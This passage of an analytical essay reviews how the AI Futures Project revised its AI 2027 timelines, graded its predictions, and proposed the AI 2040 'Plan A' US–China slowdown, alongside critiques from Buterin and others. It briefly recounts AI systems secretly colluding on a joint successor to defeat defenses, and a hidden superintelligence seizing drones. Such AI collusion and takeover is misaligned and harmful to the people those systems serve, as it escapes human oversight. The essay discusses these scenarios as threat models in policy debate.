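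The armed forces would have to prepare very differently for the two dates. Readiness for a war over Taiwan depends on ships, missiles and trained troops that already exist or are nearly ready. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. It could help with hacking almost immediately, but the armed forces would have to fight a war over Taiwan that year with weapons designed long before.

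## What the authors answered and what they changed

Since publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier again, graded its own predictions, and written a second scenario about how the United States and China might avoid an arms race. Its reasons for the new dates concern the speed of AI progress, which many of the military critics weren't disputing. Its views on war have changed less, and they appear mostly in the second scenario.

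### Later dates, then earlier ones

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project announced a "significantly improved" model of AI timelines. The Guardian reported the following week that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. On January 27, 2026, the group published a post to correct common misunderstandings of how its forecasts had changed.

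News coverage made the change look larger than it was, because the group's medians had been later than 2027 from the start. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding as 2029 and Lifland's as the early 2030s. The date in the newspapers was therefore closer to Lifland's median.

They also attributed part of the delay to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping AI researchers in early 2025. They now thought AI was helping about as much at the end of the year as they had originally believed it was at the beginning. They were cautious partly because programmers in a METR experiment took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. Anthropic's technical staff later estimated in a survey that AI doubled their coding output, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the gain for research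 as a whole was much smaller, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo now expected an automated coder, an AI that can take over an AI company's coding work, in mid-2028, and Lifland expected one in mid-2030. In August the group judged that events were running at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. If that pace held from the scenario's publication onward, superintelligence would arrive between about spring 2028 and early 2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The forecasts moved earlier again in November, after METR's study of Anthropic.

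In a July interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said the evidence he found most persuasive was the revenue of AI companies and the growing length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, although METR's test had become too easy to measure task length well. He thinks automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and that AGI would arrive well before revenue reached that level. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. If it tripled every year, it would pass $4 trillion around the end of 2030. Few business trends last that long, but the calculation shows why several years of fast growth can look like evidence for AGI by the early 2030s.

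Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't cite any military criticism among the reasons they gave in February, nor did Kokotajlo in the evidence he stressed in July. That isn't necessarily a fault, since slow Army procurement is no reason to expect slower progress at OpenAI. But the dates the group keeps revising are for automated coding and superintelligence, not for when a country could disarm a nuclear power, so the revisions don't answer Fearon.

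Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months depends more on the speed of the intelligence explosion than on its date. In February Kokotajlo's median for the step from automated coding to superintelligence was still about a year, as in *AI 2027*, but Lifland's was about two years. If one country is three months ahead, its lead is a quarter of the step if the step takes a year, and an eighth if it takes two. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't discuss the military consequences in their post.

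### What the grades measure

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their 2025 predictions by calculating how fast each trend was moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 100 percent means progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 50 percent means it is half as fast. They settled on roughly 65 percent overall and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

The individual results vary a great deal:

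- *AI 2027* expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- The leading company's valuation was supposed to reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and $500 billion in October.
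- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run.

The overall figure depends on how one combines these results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories instead of the individual predictions. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75 percent, and the median 84 percent. The score for coding tasks depends on which forecast one uses for comparison. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace of a central forecast from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 66 percent of the pace on the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

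Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and some of the verbal ones were vague enough to allow generous grading. One reader complained that they had predicted companies would update their models "frequently" without saying how often. Still, they did more than most forecasters by publishing their calculations in a spreadsheet and reporting results that made them look bad.

Hardly any of this tests the scenario's military claims. Its plot about Taiwan, the Pentagon and stolen models begins in 2026, and the robot factories come in 2028. The 2025 predictions closest to weapons are about hacking and biology. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought AI had become very good at helping people hack but were unsure what it could do alone. They considered the biological weapons prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. The companies added safeguards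 because their models might help a terrorist, which does not show that the models could help an army win a war.

One wrong prediction matters for the military plot. The scenario put its fictional American company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. In the story, a single committee can slow the most advanced AI in the world by voting to shut it down. If several companies were level, a vote at one of them would slow AI development much less, and a government that wanted to slow down would have to restrain its own industry before it could promise anything to China.

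### A plan in place of a prediction

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks should happen. Under this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement it would have arrived in 2030, two or three years later than in *AI 2027*. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the writers whose accounts of an AI takeover Steckler criticized. Scott Alexander contributed less than before and declined to be named as an author.

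The group says it changed its approach because it moved from forecasting to planning, and its announcement doesn't mention military critics. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ambitious plans for AI often prove unworkable once someone works out in detail how they would unfold, and that writing a scenario is a good way to test them. Because *AI 2040* presents a plan rather than a forecast, its peaceful ending doesn't show that the group now thinks war is less likely. The group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 percent chance that the plan would end in total catastrophe even if governments adopted it. Together, those estimates imply a chance of about 4 to 17 percent that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe.

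| Subject | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 or April 2028 | 2040, or 2030 without a deal |
| Decisive military advantage | The leading country gains one by default | The danger that the deal is meant to prevent |
| Agreement between the United States and China | AI systems negotiate it after an arms race has begun | Human leaders negotiate it in the late 2020s |
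| Robot production | Zones without the usual permits turn out a million a month | Governments limit output and inspect the zones |
| Data centers | The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese ones | Each side can destroy the other's new ones |
| Nuclear weapons | Officials ask whether AI undermines deterrence | Trusted AI systems take control of them around 2040 |

Kokotajlo still believes that superintelligence would upset the balance of power. He told 80,000 Hours that whichever country gets it first would gain so much that others might go to war to prevent it. He lists five dangers and ranks a third world war behind only losing control of AI and the concentration of power in a few hands. One reason he gives for why other countries should want a deal is that the American military could "wipe the floor" with theirs.

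He also uses nuclear weapons in the argument for a deal, saying that even a president who was confident of controlling both the AI and the country should fear that a desperate rival would respond with a nuclear attack or an assassination. So the leader of the race still has reason to fear nuclear weapons, at least until the race ends. Fearon would agree, but he thinks the leader would still have reason to fear them afterwards.

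Plan A depends less on agreement about this point than Aschenbrenner's plan does. Kokotajlo offers the risk of war, the loss of control and the concentration of power as separate reasons for a deal, and hopes that someone who rejects two of them will accept the third. An official who thinks nuclear deterrence would hold could still sign because she fears that nobody could control the AI.

### Inspecting chips and limiting robots

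In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, speaking only for himself, explains how the agreement would work when neither side trusts the other. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of big data centers. The chips would then go to sites that the other side may inspect. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of the chips.

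China might use the missing 1.5 percent to train a military AI in secret. Alexander says the group calculates that this would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. The calculation also shows that the group still thinks a large lead in AI could defeat a nuclear power, since a hidden project would otherwise be much less frightening.

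This develops Brundage's proposal to reduce the computing power that inspectors can't account for. It avoids some of the difficulty Vaynman and Volpe raised about telling civilian AI from military AI, because inspectors would watch the chips and the research whatever their purpose. But the inspectors would then see a great deal. Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models, including their algorithms but not the finished model weights. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in computing power.

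Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract China are also most likely to deter Washington. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Kokotajlo accepts that sharing algorithms is a serious concession and says the two sides can bargain over the details. Better inspections won't settle that bargain, because a government can be certain that its rival is complying and still think the agreement unfair.

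The biggest change is in the treatment of robots. *AI 2040* keeps the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, but all parties monitor them, and fast growth driven by AI has to stay inside them. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes permits that governments auction to limit new robots and computing power, with the proceeds paying for a dividend to citizens who have lost their jobs.

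Alexander gives a military reason for these limits, which is that the danger comes from extraordinary growth as much as from unequal growth. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise by 25 percent a year. After ten years the ratio would be about nine times as large, and he thinks the United States could then easily crush China. If the rates were 15 and 10 percent, the ratio would rise by only 56 percent over the same ten years.

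Despite doubts like Steckler's, the group hasn't backed away from its claims about how fast factories can expand. *AI 2040* deals with how to limit that expansion. Even with the limits, the world economy grows about 200 times larger during the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the announcement.

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) considers the economic argument weak even for someone who accepts the technological one. He writes a newsletter in favor of faster growth, so he isn't hostile to optimism about technology. He suggests that one plainly absurd premise may be reason to dismiss a whole scenario. That goes too far, since the case for inspecting chips doesn't depend on 70 percent growth, though the case for rationing robots and Alexander's worry that one economy will soon dwarf the other both do.

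### Data centers as hostages

Slowing down creates a new danger, because computing power keeps growing while the agreement lasts. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal broke down after some years, the two countries might restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, which would make the intelligence explosion even faster. He wants each side to be able to destroy what the other has built since the deal began, so that both return roughly to where they started.

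One method is a kill switch that the rival controls. Another is for the United States to build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and for China to build its own in Canada. Either government could then destroy the other's machines without bombing the other's territory or, ideally, killing anyone. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

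This resembles Mueller's idea of leaving American AI infrastructure exposed to reassure China, though he doubted that would be easy. Moving the infrastructure abroad would be even harder, because Canada would have to accept Chinese data centers that the United States might destroy, and investors would have to pay for American data centers within easy reach of Chinese missiles.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has limits. Under Plan A each country risks losing computers instead of cities, and a government that expected to win a renewed race might accept that loss. China would also have more to fear from a breakdown. If both sides lost everything built since the deal, the United States would again have more computing power than China, though it would have given away its secret algorithms by then. An American president who thought he could win might be tempted to cause a breakdown.

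Kokotajlo answers part of this by arguing that both economies would depend more on the new data centers every year the deal lasts, so destroying them would do both countries more economic damage. He says this would mostly prevent the special risk of war from building superintelligence, but he doesn't claim that it would end conflict between great powers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the more practical difficulty that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. Even if each government can destroy the other's data centers, the two still need a way to settle disagreements about whether a new model is too dangerous.

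In the online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter preferred dismantling the chip industry altogether. The commenter argued that in a world with few chips and robots, a secret AI project would have to build its own factories and drone armies, which other countries would notice and bomb. Under Plan A, the robots and drones would already exist, and a secret superintelligence might only need to take control of them. A defender of the plan replied that the same secret project would give its owner less of an advantage if everyone else had advanced AI too, but conceded that the answer wasn't obvious.

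The commenter's point fits Steckler's argument that old, unconnected equipment protects a country from its own AI. *AI 2040* gives up much of that protection in exchange for growth, and relies on inspections and AI systems that monitor each other.

The group's plan ends with governments giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons, once researchers are very sure that the systems are trustworthy, which Alexander says might happen around 2040. People would go on making ordinary policy, but the AI would refuse if a leader tried to launch missiles for no reason. That would remove one way for a nuclear war to start, but deterrence would then depend on rivals believing that the AI would fire after a real attack. Fearon would protect nuclear forces by keeping them apart from outside computer systems. Under the group's plan, if the researchers were wrong about the AI, nobody could easily take the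 weapons back.

### Buterin on defense

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum and isn't a military analyst, makes an objection about defense similar to Fearon's in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects powerful AI later than 2027, but he sets the dates aside and asks what would happen if the technology in the scenario existed. He argues that the scenario has the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Yet a chart in the scenario shows cures for cancer and aging by 2029, even in the pessimistic ending. People with medicine that advanced should also be much harder to kill with a disease.

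Buterin starts with the biological weapons that kill nearly everyone in the race ending. He thinks better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter. Immediate testing could cut what remained to a third by letting infected people know to stay home, and stronger immune defenses could reduce it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these make an 18-fold reduction. He gives a range of perhaps 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles.

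An 18-fold reduction in transmission would only just stop measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so the reduction would bring that number down to one or less. A tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would still spread, though much more slowly. The weapon in *AI 2027* also spreads silently. If tests missed it, people wouldn't know to stay at home, and the reduction would be only sixfold. Each person infected with a disease as contagious as measles would then infect two or three others. To detect such a weapon, Buterin proposes monitoring the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences, and his defense depends heavily on how well that works.

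Buterin doesn't need a perfect defense, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and could lose it. Fearon's argument about a disarming first strike has the same form. In both, the attacker gambles on a complicated operation that it can't fully rehearse, but it fears retaliation by a state in Fearon's argument and a fight with the survivors in Buterin's.

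Hacking could ruin these defenses, so Buterin also argues that security will eventually favor the defender. An attacker who alone has a superhuman tool for finding faults in software will find many, but developers who have the tool too can find the faults before releasing the software. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good argument about new software once defenders have good AI, but it is less reassuring about the months before then, when Aschenbrenner expects an attack.

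To defend against superhuman persuasion, he wants people to have AI advisers that are loyal to them. An adviser slightly less intelligent than the persuader could still point out its tricks. He thinks it might be enough, at first, for the officials and programmers who make the important decisions to have such advisers.

AI 2027 is somewhat less one-sided than Buterin suggests. The two countries' arsenals improve together, and the defenses fail because the countries' AI systems secretly cooperate on a joint successor. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories, the second strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings. That is true only if the second strongest is on the side of the people in the buildings. He recognizes this problem, since one of his conditions is that the successor AI doesn't control everyone's local security.

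He therefore reaches a different policy conclusion from Aschenbrenner. He favors slowing superintelligence down, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware, and warns against exempting the military. He also wants AI to spread widely enough that no country or company gets far ahead, because he thinks a single dominant AI would be dangerous even if its makers meant well. On that view, a two-year American lead would leave everyone else defenseless if the American system proved untrustworthy.

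Kokotajlo's later plan, Plan A, moves some way toward this position. It spreads AI among many companies and countries, and his answer to terrorists with AI is "defensive accelerationism", which means investing heavily in protection against their attacks. He says in the interview that the group didn't invent the term, but he doesn't name Buterin, who has promoted the idea since 2023.

A large disagreement remains between Kokotajlo and Buterin. Kokotajlo recommends these protections mainly against terrorists and thinks biological attack may be easier than defense. To deal with a superintelligence that turns on people, he relies on delay and on research into making AI trustworthy before anyone builds one. Buterin also wants delay, but he wants the world to have some chance even if the research fails.

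### Aschenbrenner's plan two years on

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record. Dubach compared them with events up to May 2026 and found that many of the forecasts about technology and energy had held up. Aschenbrenner expected models to improve by thinking for longer before they answered, and OpenAI released a model that did so a few months later. He also expected electricity to limit the growth of data centers, which it has.

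His plan for winning the race has fared much worse. He wanted the government to bring the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that startups were "not fit to handle WMDs" (weapons of mass destruction). The companies were still private and competing in May 2026, although Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The US government had approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell some powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Those sales make it harder to build the lead of perhaps two years that the plan depends on.

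According to Dubach, Aschenbrenner also wants the threat of nuclear retaliation to protect American data centers. This is in tension with his claim that superintelligence will probably defeat a nuclear deterrent. Both could be true if deterrence works until superintelligence overcomes it, but China would then have to leave the data centers alone while they produced the means to disarm it. By contrast, Kokotajlo and his colleagues now recommend that each country put its new data centers where the other can destroy them.

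Accurate predictions about electricity and about AI models thinking longer do little to support the claims about submarines and missile interceptors, which nobody can test until far more capable AI exists. Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing for computing and energy than for political coalitions, whose decisions follow no regular trend. The same caution applies to his forecasts of war, because an enemy that foresees a trend has good reason to disrupt it.
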